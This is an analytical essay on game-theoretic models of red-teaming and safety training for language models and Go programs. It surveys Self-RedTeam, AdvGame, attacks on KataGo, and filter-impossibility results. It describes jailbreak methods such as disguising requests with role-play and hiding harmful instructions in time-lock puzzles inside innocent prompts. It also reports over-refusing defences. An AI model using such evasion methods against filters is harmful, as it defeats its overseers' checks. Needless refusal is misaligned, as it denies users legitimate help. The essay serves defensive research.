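An equilibrium strategy helps a defender only if the defender can find it. Nobody can solve the game for a large neural network directly, so developers train the network against an attacker and hope that the two settle into an equilibrium. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an attacker who writes prompts and a model that answers them reach a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the model's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The paper's training method is called Self-RedTeam.

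### The proof

The attacker sends a prompt, the defender model replies, and a judge, another trained model, scores the exchange between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. A plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender's goal is a high score and the attacker's is a low one. Let v be the average score in equilibrium.

1. The defender could refuse every prompt and score 0 whatever the attacker did. Its equilibrium strategy is a best response, so it does at least as well, and v ≥ 0.
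2. The attacker could send one particular prompt x every time. His equilibrium strategy is also a best response, so this change cannot push the average score below v.
3. The reply to x therefore scores at least v, which is at least 0. Since unsafe replies score −1, the reply to x is safe.

This is the general guarantee of zero-sum games, applied to an attacker who always sends the same prompt. It holds even for prompts that the attacker never sends in equilibrium.

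The last step of the proof treats the reply to a prompt as fixed, but language models usually draw their replies at random. For random replies, the proof limits only the average score. Suppose v = 0, and the model answers some prompt helpfully half the time, scoring 1, and harmfully half the time, scoring −1. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt. If he never sends it, the defender loses nothing by answering it this way, so the behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. It lies off the equilibrium path, like the empty threat to shut down a whole service. MAGIC, a similar training method, has a stronger guarantee.

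### Testing the premises

A model that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem and can even be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only a request to which no reply scores above 0, the defender cannot improve on refusing, and the attacker cannot lower a score that is 0 for every prompt. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the model is useful. This problem also occurs in practice. When Liu and colleagues tested an earlier defence called LLM-LAT on a Llama model, it almost eliminated harmful replies, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

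Self-RedTeam tries to prevent this by including harmless prompts in training and scoring refusals separately. The judge adds h to the defender's score if the reply is harmless and subtracts h if it is harmful. It also adds f if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and subtracts f otherwise.

| Reply | To a harmful prompt | To a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | h + f | h − f |
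| Harmless answer | h − f | h + f |
| Harmful answer | −h − f | −h + f |

Refusals no longer always score 0. If h and f are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt also scores 0, so a reply that scores 0 may not be safe, and the original proof fails. A different argument works if the network can represent a perfect model, which would score h + f, the maximum, on every prompt. The value of the game is then h + f, so an equilibrium strategy must also score h + f on every prompt. This rules out both the model that refuses everything and the one that answers some prompt harmfully half the time.

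Training also rewards both sides for using a required format, and the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request. These rewards are not part of the zero-sum score. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as limits on the strategies each side may use, and state that the theorem then applies unchanged. It doesn't quite, because the first step of the proof uses a model that refuses everything, and one of the limits excludes that model by forbidding the defender to refuse harmless requests. Another limit requires the attacker to remain capable of writing harmless prompts, which arguably excludes an attacker that sends one harmful prompt forever. The proof could instead use a model that refuses only harmful prompts, but the guarantee would still cover only attackers that respect the limits, which real attackers don't have to do.

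In practice, a player who breaks a limit only loses some reward. According to the appendix, large enough penalties bring the result close to an equilibrium. But if each side could still gain up to δ by changing strategy, the proof shows only that the average score on every prompt is at least −2δ. With δ = 0.05, a model whose safe replies all score 0 could answer a given prompt harmfully 10% of the time.

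The theorem covers only what the judge counts as unsafe, so the judge's accuracy is a separate problem. If the judge overlooks some kind of harm, training doesn't reward the defender for avoiding it or the attacking model for provoking it. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and the model still improved on 8 of 11 safety measures when the original judge, WildGuard, evaluated it. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from the peculiarities of one judge, but two judges can miss the same harms.

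The assumption that payoffs are opposed matters less, because a worst-case guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants. The remaining question is whether training converges to the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee this.

### How well Self-RedTeam works

A single network plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a request, trying to get a harmful answer if the request is harmful and a refusal if it is harmless. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. It can reason privately in both roles. Reinforcement learning then makes the outputs that earned high rewards more likely.

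Liu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Four already had safety training, and the fifth was a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. For the models with safety training, the paper reports safety improvements of up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. That figure matches the ordinary Llama model's result on plain harmful requests, where its failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests succeeded much more often, both before and after training. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. WildJailbreak is a fixed collection of disguised requests, PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the model's answers, and X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns of conversation.

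| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 86.6 → 53.9 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 76 → 66 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5 → 21.4 | not reported | not reported |

Clearly, these models are safer than before but have not reached the theorem's equilibrium. X-Teaming may do so well partly because the training game consists of one prompt and one reply, so training never exposes the model to an attack that builds up over a conversation.

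Training against a fixed collection of attacks also makes a model safer, so the fairest baseline for Self-RedTeam is a model trained only as defender, with the same additional examples of good conversation. At 14 billion parameters, this baseline failed on 50.5% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam. The advantage was smaller at 7 billion parameters (56.6% and 48.9%), and the two methods were nearly equal on the disguised requests in another benchmark, HarmBench (15.9% and 16.1%).

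Training against a changing opponent made a bigger difference to the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

In training, the defender avoided harmful replies almost 100% of the time, and the appendix presents this as evidence that the penalties were strong enough to push training towards the safe equilibrium. But the baseline trained on fixed attacks also reached near-perfect harmlessness in training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Winning against the training opponent shows that the defender has found a good response to that opponent, but not that the two are in equilibrium.

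### AdvGame drops the zero-sum assumption

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, consider the zero-sum game poor for training. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps with a harmless request nor properly refuses a harmful one. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker only for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. It also uses separate networks for the two roles, because a network that can write attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. A judge compares two outputs instead of scoring each one, and a running average of each network's recent versions generates the training examples.

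Paulus and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and on versions of it trained by each method. TAP, like PAIR, searches for readable prompts, while GCG adds strings of characters that are meaningless to people. The success rates are in per cent.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
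| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

AdvGame does far better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, the only kind it trains on, but no better against GCG. PAIR's 37.2% success rate against Self-RedTeam is about twice the 18.5% that Liu and colleagues reported, although Paulus and colleagues used a version supplied by Self-RedTeam's developers. Success rates depend heavily on how a tester sets up and judges an attack, so comparisons across papers are risky. After AdvGame training, the Llama model answered 69.9% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.8% and slightly below the 72.8% for Self-RedTeam.

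The attacker's learning contributed less to AdvGame's improvement than the judge's comparisons or the running average did. The full method failed on 8.5% of WildJailbreak prompts. The failure rate was 16.6% when the attacker didn't learn to attack better, 30.8% when the judge scored outputs singly, and 49.5% without the running average. A variant closer to Self-RedTeam, which used scores instead of comparisons but kept AdvGame's payoffs and separate networks, failed on 22.3%, against 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. Because the variant and Self-RedTeam differ in both their payoffs and whether the networks are separate, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the zero-sum assumption.

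Paulus and colleagues also argue that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium. The defender sees each prompt before replying, so its best reply to one prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends others. If the defender could store a separate rule for every prompt, one strategy would be best against all attackers, and the players could not cycle between strategies. However, the argument lets the reply depend on the original request behind the prompt, and the defender sees only the prompt. If a prompt could have come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses each. A larger problem in practice is that real networks don't store a separate rule for each prompt. Changing the reply to one prompt changes the replies to others, and training corrects the model only on prompts that somebody sends.

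### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones, all the premises of the safety theorem that concern payoffs hold exactly. The rules determine the winner, so no judge can be wrong, and one player's win is the other's loss. The attack surface is small, because a player can only place a stone or pass. If training falls short of the equilibrium in Go, the cause must be the training method.

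KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, became superhuman through self-play, learning from games against itself. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested how close KataGo had come to one by training opponents against a frozen copy. These opponents could use the copy's network to evaluate any position but could not see its weights.

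Wang and colleagues' first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, and was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule about passing stopped it. Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found a different weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computation, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

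The attacker beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, yet the attacker does not play Go well and loses to human amateurs. Researchers had argued that such cycles become rare among strong players, which would make it safer to rely on self-play. Human experts have also learned to beat KataGo with the same strategy, without help from a computer.

### Defences for KataGo

KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attacks, a network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against this network, the attacker won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

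Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against all three defences. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the result for the December 2023 network at the deepest search.

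| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
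| | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Searching 64 positions per move is enough for the 2023 and 2024 networks to play at a superhuman level. The transformer is weaker and needs about 32,768 to match the best humans. In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets the opponent take two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then blocks the expected recapture.

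The defences do make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table, for example, almost never won against a deeper search. But most of the successful attacks are variations on the original ring, and a person who understands the ring can defend against all of them about equally easily. KataGo evidently learned to handle the particular rings it had seen. Its developer had suggested that a convolutional network judges the safety of stones by a local rule that fails for large groups, but the transformer's losses are evidence against this explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues test a hybrid of the two designs against the ring attack and describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

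Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders against known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if somebody can find a way to produce them with less computation.

### Why training can cycle or stop short

Alternating best responses can fail to reach the equilibrium even in a game as small as the two-route game, where the defender's equilibrium strategy is to guard the first route with probability 3/4. Suppose instead that each side responds to the other's latest move. The defender guards the first route, the attacker takes the second, the defender moves to the second, the attacker takes the first, and the defender returns to the first. The defender spends half its time on each route and never gets closer to the equilibrium.

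Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a classifier, works the same way. The developer finds the worst alterations for the current classifier, trains on the altered inputs, and repeats. Balcan and colleagues proved that this process may not converge even for the linear classifiers in their game, which has an equilibrium. The attacker always shifts a non-robust feature against its current weight, so the next round of training reverses the weight's sign.

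This would hardly matter with one such feature, but Balcan and colleagues showed that with enough of them and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier as a whole never settles. In their experiment with about 2,000 such features, alternating training produced a classifier that was right on every unattacked input and wrong on every attacked one, while the robust classifier was right on 70% of inputs.

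They also tried a method that takes the attacker's response into account while choosing the weights, instead of waiting for the next round. On pictures of the digits 0 and 1, it classified about 80% of attacked pictures correctly after ten rounds, against about 20% for alternating training. Alternating training did worse the more thoroughly the classifier adapted in each round, because the classifier moved closer to a best response to an attack that was about to change. But the other method relies on a simple formula for the worst attack on a linear classifier, and neural networks have no such formula.

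Another remedy is to respond to the opponent's whole history. George Brown proposed this in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that in finite zero-sum games the frequencies of the moves converge to an equilibrium. In the two-route game, the defender would end up guarding the first route three quarters of the time. However, the latest move may keep changing, and a developer who deploys only the latest network deploys a single move rather than the average. AdvGame's running average may help for a related reason, but Robinson's theorem does not apply to it, because averaging the weights of networks is not the same as mixing their strategies.

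Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds failed differently. With a moderate amount of search, each new defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers, so training was making progress rather than going in circles, but there was always another ring that it had not covered. Ordinary self-play covers even less, because KataGo meets only positions that arise between two copies of itself. If neither copy builds rings, neither learns that they are dangerous, and the program can look unbeatable when tested only against itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, and point to methods that have approximated equilibria in poker and the board game Stratego.

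### Exploitability and failed attacks

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from the best possible guarantee. For a defender's strategy s in a zero-sum game, it is

e(s) = max over r of L(s, r) − V,

where r is the attacker's strategy, L the defender's expected loss and V the value of the game, as before. Exploitability is the extra loss that the best possible attacker can inflict, and it is zero exactly when s guarantees the value.

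Any single attack r gives a lower bound on the exploitability e(s), since L(s, r) − V cannot exceed e(s). In the two-route game, the value is 0.75. A defender who guards each route half the time loses 1.5 on average if the attacker takes the first route, so the exploitability is 0.75. A tester who tries only the second route measures a loss of 0.5, which is below the value, so the defence looks excellent.

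If Go players take each colour equally often, the game is symmetric, and its value is a win rate of one half for each side. KataGo, which lost 97% of its games, therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. For the May 2024 network, which lost 56%, the lower bound is only 0.06. An attacker's win rate of 42% does not show that a program is exploitable by this measure, because even a perfect player could lose half its games to another perfect player. Losing that often is still alarming when the attacker is such a poor player, so Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid.

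For language models, the bound is easier to interpret if the only loss is a harmful reply. A model can avoid that loss completely by refusing everything, so the value of the game is 0 and any attack's success rate is a lower bound on exploitability. PAIR succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen model 7.2% of the time, so its exploitability was at least 0.072. GCG raised the bound to 0.253, and a better attack could raise it further.

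An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attacker is bad, and the win rate alone doesn't show which. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did rather poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat. The attacker of round 9, which trained for longer, beat all three of those defenders even when they searched deeply, so the earlier results alone might have wrongly suggested that the defenders were robust.

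## Whether the attacker has a winning strategy

A winning strategy guarantees success whatever the other player does. The ring attack on KataGo won more than 97% of games, but it is not a winning strategy, because KataGo's developers later trained a network that usually beat it. People who claim that attackers of AI systems always win may mean any of three things. Let W(s, r) be 1 if attack r succeeds against defence s, and 0 if it fails.

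- There is a universal attack: one r with W(s, r) = 1 for every s.
- There is no safe defence: every s has some r with W(s, r) = 1.
- The attacker's expected gain is positive when both sides play their best, even after he has paid for the attack.

The two-route game has no safe defence, since one route is always open, and no universal attack, since the defender may be guarding whichever route the attacker takes. The attacker's expected gain is 0.75. He has a winning strategy if he can see which route the defender guards, because he can take the other one, but he has none if he must choose blindly. The lack of a safe defence therefore guarantees success only to an attacker who knows the defence, or who can try one attack after another while the defence stays the same.

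When both sides have finitely many pure strategies, attacks are free and only success counts, the attacker's expected gain is positive exactly when there is no safe defence. Without a safe defence, every defence loses to at least one of his m attacks, so he can pick an attack at random and succeed with probability at least 1/m. A safe defence would hold his gain to 0. But 1/m is tiny if he has a billion attacks, and even a small cost per attempt can outweigh it. In the inspection game, misuse succeeded in 5% of sessions, but the attacker's expected payoff was 0.

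### Zermelo's theorem

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a result about chess that applies to any game in which two players move in turn, both see every earlier move, chance plays no part, and play ends after a limited number of moves. In such a game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. If the rules don't allow draws, one player therefore has a winning strategy.

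The proof uses backward induction. We mark each final position with the player who has won it, then work back towards the start. If the player to move can reach a position marked for him, we mark the current position for him too. Otherwise, all his moves lead to positions marked for his opponent, so we mark the current position for the opponent. The player marked on the opening position has the winning strategy.

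Go meets the conditions if the rules forbid repeating an earlier position and give White an extra half point, which makes ties impossible. Either Black or White therefore has a winning strategy, but nobody knows which, because a full-sized board has far too many positions to mark.

Some attacks on AI systems also meet the conditions of Zermelo's theorem. Suppose a company publishes a deterministic filter, and the attacker studies it and then sends one prompt of limited length. The company loses if a harmful prompt gets through or if the filter blocks harmless ones. By the theorem, either some filter makes no mistakes or the attacker can beat every filter. Which is true depends on what filters the company can build.

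The theorem no longer applies once either side hides something. In the two-route game neither player has a winning strategy, because any fixed choice loses to one of the opponent's choices and neither can see what the other has chosen. Chance can also rule out a winning strategy. If a language model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 1,000 times, an attacker who sends the prompt 1,000 times succeeds with a probability of about 63%. With 10,000 attempts his chance is above 99.99%, so success is almost certain but never guaranteed. In such games it is more useful to ask what probability of success each side can secure, which is the value of the game.

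In 1975, Donald Martin extended Zermelo's result to a very large class of games that go on forever. His theorem still requires that both players see everything and that nothing happens by chance, so it applies to an endless contest between attacks and repairs only if the contest meets both conditions.

### Vassilev's incompleteness argument

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no fixed set of guardrails is a safe defence. His proof uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent and sufficiently strong set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Chaitin's version concerns the lengths of computer programs.

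1. There are infinitely many harmful prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So there are infinitely many harmful prompts that no program of this length can output.
3. Suppose the guardrails could prove this about even one prompt. A search program could then go through all prompts and all proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt.
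4. The search program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. If n is large, the whole program is shorter than n bits, so a short program outputs a prompt that no short program can output.

This contradiction means that the guardrails can never prove the statement about any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many. Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

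The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to output a prompt, whereas a filter has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev also takes his prompts from the set that the policy already blocks. A filter that blocks everything satisfies all the premises, and nobody can get a prompt past it. The proof doesn't require the filter to let harmless prompts through, and it would need that premise to show that every useful filter can be bypassed.

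Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length, but here the argument has a further problem. It requires n to exceed the length of the search program, which has to contain the guardrails. But n cannot be much larger than the longest prompt, because a program can output any prompt by storing it. A limit of a million tokens, at Vassilev's average of four characters each, allows about 32 million bits of text. A guardrail model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits, so no suitable n exists. Because the number of prompts is finite, a complete list of the harmful ones would also be a perfect filter, though it would be far too long for anyone to write.

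None of this makes real guardrails safe. Vassilev's argument from the ambiguity of language is more persuasive. A request to explain how people break a bank's encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a finite set of rules has to deal with endlessly many ways of wording it. This is a good reason to expect holes in any real filter, but it is not a proof.

Even if the theorem held as stated, the attacker would still have to find the prompt, and Vassilev notes that his proof does not show how. A prompt that beats the present guardrails may also fail against the next version. In its June 2026 announcement of the paper, NIST therefore recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating continuously and preparing to recover quickly. Vassilev says in the announcement that the goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford, which would leave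 vulnerabilities in the system but remove the attacker's expected gain.

### Filters that cannot keep up with the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit that does concern harmful prompts. In their setting, a company puts a filter in front of a language model it does not trust. The company can query the model while training the filter, but the filter cannot examine the model's weights. The filter must accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source, so it cannot simply block everything. It must also run faster than the model, because a company that had a trusted filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead.

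The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that takes little time to create but a set amount of computation to open. In the best-known design, opening the puzzle means squaring a number repeatedly. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors are thought not to help. Ball and colleagues hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, then hide the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time recovers the instruction and follows it, but a filter that runs for much less time cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

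Similar results have been proved for other filters. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A polynomial-time filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

| What the filter does | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | All that are much faster than the model |
| Checks prompts, while model and attacker share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All polynomial-time filters |
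| Checks prompts, while the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
| Checks replies | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even some slower than the model |
| Rewrites prompts | A watermark survives the rewriting | All efficient filters limited to those edits |

For the filters in the table's top row, one way of generating prompts gets past every filter that is much faster than the model. The attack is universal only against such filters, and only for a model that the proof constructs for the purpose. Ball and colleagues concede that this model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had looked purely theoretical. This is a fair warning to anyone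 who buys a model from a supplier they distrust, since the supplier could build in the behaviour on purpose, but it is weaker evidence about a model whose developers are trying to make it safe.

The result on filtering replies depends on how the proof defines harm. Ball and colleagues choose both the model and the standard of harm so that no efficient filter can tell harmful replies from safe ones. They note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a business plan with hidden consequences than to a list of bomb ingredients.

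Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from external filters alone and requires access to the model's internals. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame train the model itself to refuse, so these theorems don't apply to them.

### More disguises than the defender can cover

A defender may also run short of resources long before it reaches any limit of logic or cryptography. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who disguises a harmful request using skills such as metaphor or role-play. He has intent i with probability p(i) and chooses one of N combinations of skills to hide it. The defender divides a total effort of c, where c is at most N, among all pairs of an intent and a combination. One unit of effort on a pair catches every prompt of that kind, and half a unit catches half of them. The attacker's payoff is 1 if his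 prompt gets through and 0 otherwise.

For each intent, the attacker picks the combination that the defender is least likely to catch. It makes no sense for the defender to protect some combinations of an intent better than others, because he will simply use the weakest. If it spends q on an intent, it should therefore spread q evenly over the N combinations, and it then catches the attacker with probability q/N whenever he has that intent. Each unit of effort thus lowers his overall chance of success by p(i)/N. This is largest for the likeliest intent, so the defender spends its whole budget there. The value of the game is

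1 − (c/N) × max p(i),

where max p(i) is the probability of the likeliest intent. The attacker can secure this value by choosing among the combinations with equal probability.

With 20 skills used one at a time, a budget of 10 and five equally likely intents, the value is 1 − (10/20) × (1/5) = 0.9. If the attacker combines three skills, N rises to 1,140 and the value to 0.998. The defender would need a budget of 570 to bring it back to 0.9. When all intents are equally likely, the formula gives the share of pairs that the budget cannot cover. There are 100 pairs with single skills and 5,700 with combinations of three, and the defender can cover ten in either case.

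A value of 0.998 is a very high expected gain, but it doesn't give the attacker a universal attack. It also depends on the assumption that effort spent on one combination gives no protection against any other. Under this assumption, a filter that has learned to recognise a harmful request in a poem would be no better at recognising it in a poem with a role-play added. Wu and colleagues call this the conservative case, meaning it is deliberately pessimistic for the defender.

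The game also treats every prompt that gets through as equally useful to the attacker. In an extended version, Wu and colleagues assume that the answers become less useful as he combines more skills, because he has to extract what he wanted from, say, an allegory in verse. If their usefulness falls to zero, his best number of skills is finite, and the defender can concentrate on moderately complicated disguises. Wu and colleagues also propose misleading the attacker about where the weak points are, which works only if he believes what he observes.

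### When repairs eventually close every hole

Wu and colleagues give the defender a fixed budget to allocate once. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, instead let the defender keep finding and repairing flaws. They start with a fixed list of N possible attacks. An attack counts as covered when it no longer works or, for a model that answers at random, when its chance of working falls below a chosen threshold. They make three assumptions about every round of testing:

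- Each attack that is still open has at least some probability e > 0 of being discovered, whatever has happened so far.
- The defender repairs every flaw it discovers before the next round.
- Repairs last, so later updates never reopen an old flaw.

Under these assumptions, the probability that at least one attack is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − e)^t. In each round, an open attack escapes discovery with probability at most 1 − e, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and the defender permanently closes any attack the testers discover. Each attack is therefore still open after t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)^t, even if the rounds are not independent. The probability that at least one of the N attacks is open is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which gives the bound. The bound goes to zero as t grows, so with probability 1 the defender closes all the attacks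 after a finite number of rounds.

If there are 1,000 attacks and e is 1%, about 1,150 rounds are enough to close them all with 99% probability. With a million attacks and the same e, about 1,830 rounds are enough. The increase is this small only because e stayed the same. If testers can examine only a fixed number of attacks per round, they are less likely to find any particular one as the list grows, so e falls.

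The defender's effort can decline over time and still meet Majumdar and Chavan's condition, which is that the chances of finding a particular flaw in each round add up to infinity. If the chance in round t is 1/t, starting with round 2, the flaw is still open after round t with probability 1/t, and the defender eventually closes it. If the chance falls as 1/t², the flaw stays open forever with probability one half. A company that tests hard before launch and then tests less and less may not meet the condition.

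Majumdar and Chavan accept Vassilev's theorem, although theirs seems to contradict it. They point out that he considers a fixed set of guardrails, while theirs changes. Suppose that attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and that in round t the defence covers the first t. The defence misses infinitely many attacks in every round, yet it eventually covers each one. If the list were finite, the two claims would conflict, because the last repair would produce a defence that misses nothing. The theorems are compatible if the list includes only some of the possible attacks, or if the updates can produce kinds of defence that Vassilev's theorem excludes.

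The three assumptions are demanding, and cryptography shows how badly the one about discovery can fail. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret key of 128 random bits, similar to Ball and colleagues' construction. A tester who guesses one key per round has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of finding it each round. Because that chance is above zero, the theorem still implies that the tester will eventually find the key, but no defender can wait that long.

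Repairs do not always last either. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that later training can undo a model's safety training. They suggest keeping every attack found in a permanent test set, along with harmless prompts that the model must still answer. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything would pass, just as it would satisfy Self-RedTeam's safety theorem.

### Attack surfaces that keep growing

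Developers keep giving models longer memories and more tools, and each addition makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan therefore let the list of attacks grow without limit, while keeping it finite at any given time. Each attack can now have its own lower limit on the chance of discovery. They prove that, with probability 1, the defender eventually covers each attack and keeps it covered. For any fixed limit on conversation length, the defender also finishes covering the attacks in finite time, because only finitely many fit within that limit.

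Yet the defender may never have all attacks covered at once. Suppose two new attacks appear each round, and testers find and close each open attack with a probability of 5% per round. An attack then stays open for 20 rounds on average, so once the process settles, about 40 are open at any time. An attacker who is willing to switch to whichever attacks are open can therefore continue indefinitely, even though any particular attack will eventually be closed.

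Who wins can depend entirely on who moves last. In the earlier example of the numbered attacks, suppose the defender chooses a number n and blocks all attacks up to n. If the attacker sees n, he uses attack n + 1 and always wins. If the defender knows the probabilities with which the attacker chooses, it can pick n so large that his attack is almost always blocked. Under the minimax theorem the order makes no difference, but the theorem requires finitely many strategies, and this game has no value. A real defender cannot block arbitrarily many attacks, so the advantage of moving last is more realistic for the attacker.

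### Whether repairs generalise

Wu and colleagues' pessimistic result and Majumdar and Chavan's optimistic one both depend heavily on how much protection the defender gets from a single repair. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round of testing picks one of them at random. If k attacks are still open, the testers find one with probability k/1,000, so they wait 1,000/k rounds on average for the next discovery. Adding up these waits from k = 1,000 down to k = 1 gives

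1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 rounds.

The final attack alone takes 1,000 rounds on average, because nearly every test by then picks something the defender has already repaired.

If the attacks fall into ten families of 100, and finding any one attack leads to a repair that blocks its whole family, the same calculation with 10 in place of 1,000 gives about 29 rounds.

Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' game, the number of families replaces N in the formula if a unit of effort on one combination protects every combination in its family equally well. The table shows the result for 1,000 combinations, a budget of 10 and five equally likely intents, along with the expected time to close 1,000 attacks.

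| What one repair covers | Separate repairs needed | Expected rounds to close all attacks | Attacker's success rate in Wu and colleagues' game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attack | 1,000 | 7,485 | 99.8% |
| 10 attacks | 100 | 519 | 98% |
| 100 attacks | 10 | 29 | 80% |
| All attacks | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the defender needs only one unit of effort for each of the five intents and has ten.

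Weak generalisation can be enough if it is broad. Suppose effort on one combination gives a tenth as much protection to every other combination for the same intent. With 1,140 combinations and a budget of 10, the defender can then cover one intent completely, and the attacker's success rate drops from 99.8% to about 80%. Wu and colleagues consider partial transfer in their extended game, where they limit the total protection that each combination can receive from effort on all of them. This limit still allows cases where defending once covers everything, although they state that it excludes them. If one combination passed on full protection to all the others, each of those would receive only two units in total, one from that combination and one from effort on itself.

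Imperfect repairs delay the defender less than rarely encountered families do. If a repair closes the family only half the time, and failed repairs do no damage, the expected number of rounds rises from 29 to about 59. But if nine families are easy to find and the tenth turns up once in 1,000 rounds, the defender will need at least 1,000 rounds on average, however well its repairs generalise.

Experiments suggest that real repairs generalise to some extent. AdvGame trained its defender only on readable prompts, yet this also cut the success rate of GCG's meaningless strings by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that protection never carries over. But the Go results are evidence against there being only a few large families of attacks, since KataGo trained on many rings and kept losing to new ones. What looks like one family to a person may be hundreds of separate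 attacks for a network, and how long the repairs take depends on how the network generalises between attacks.

### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

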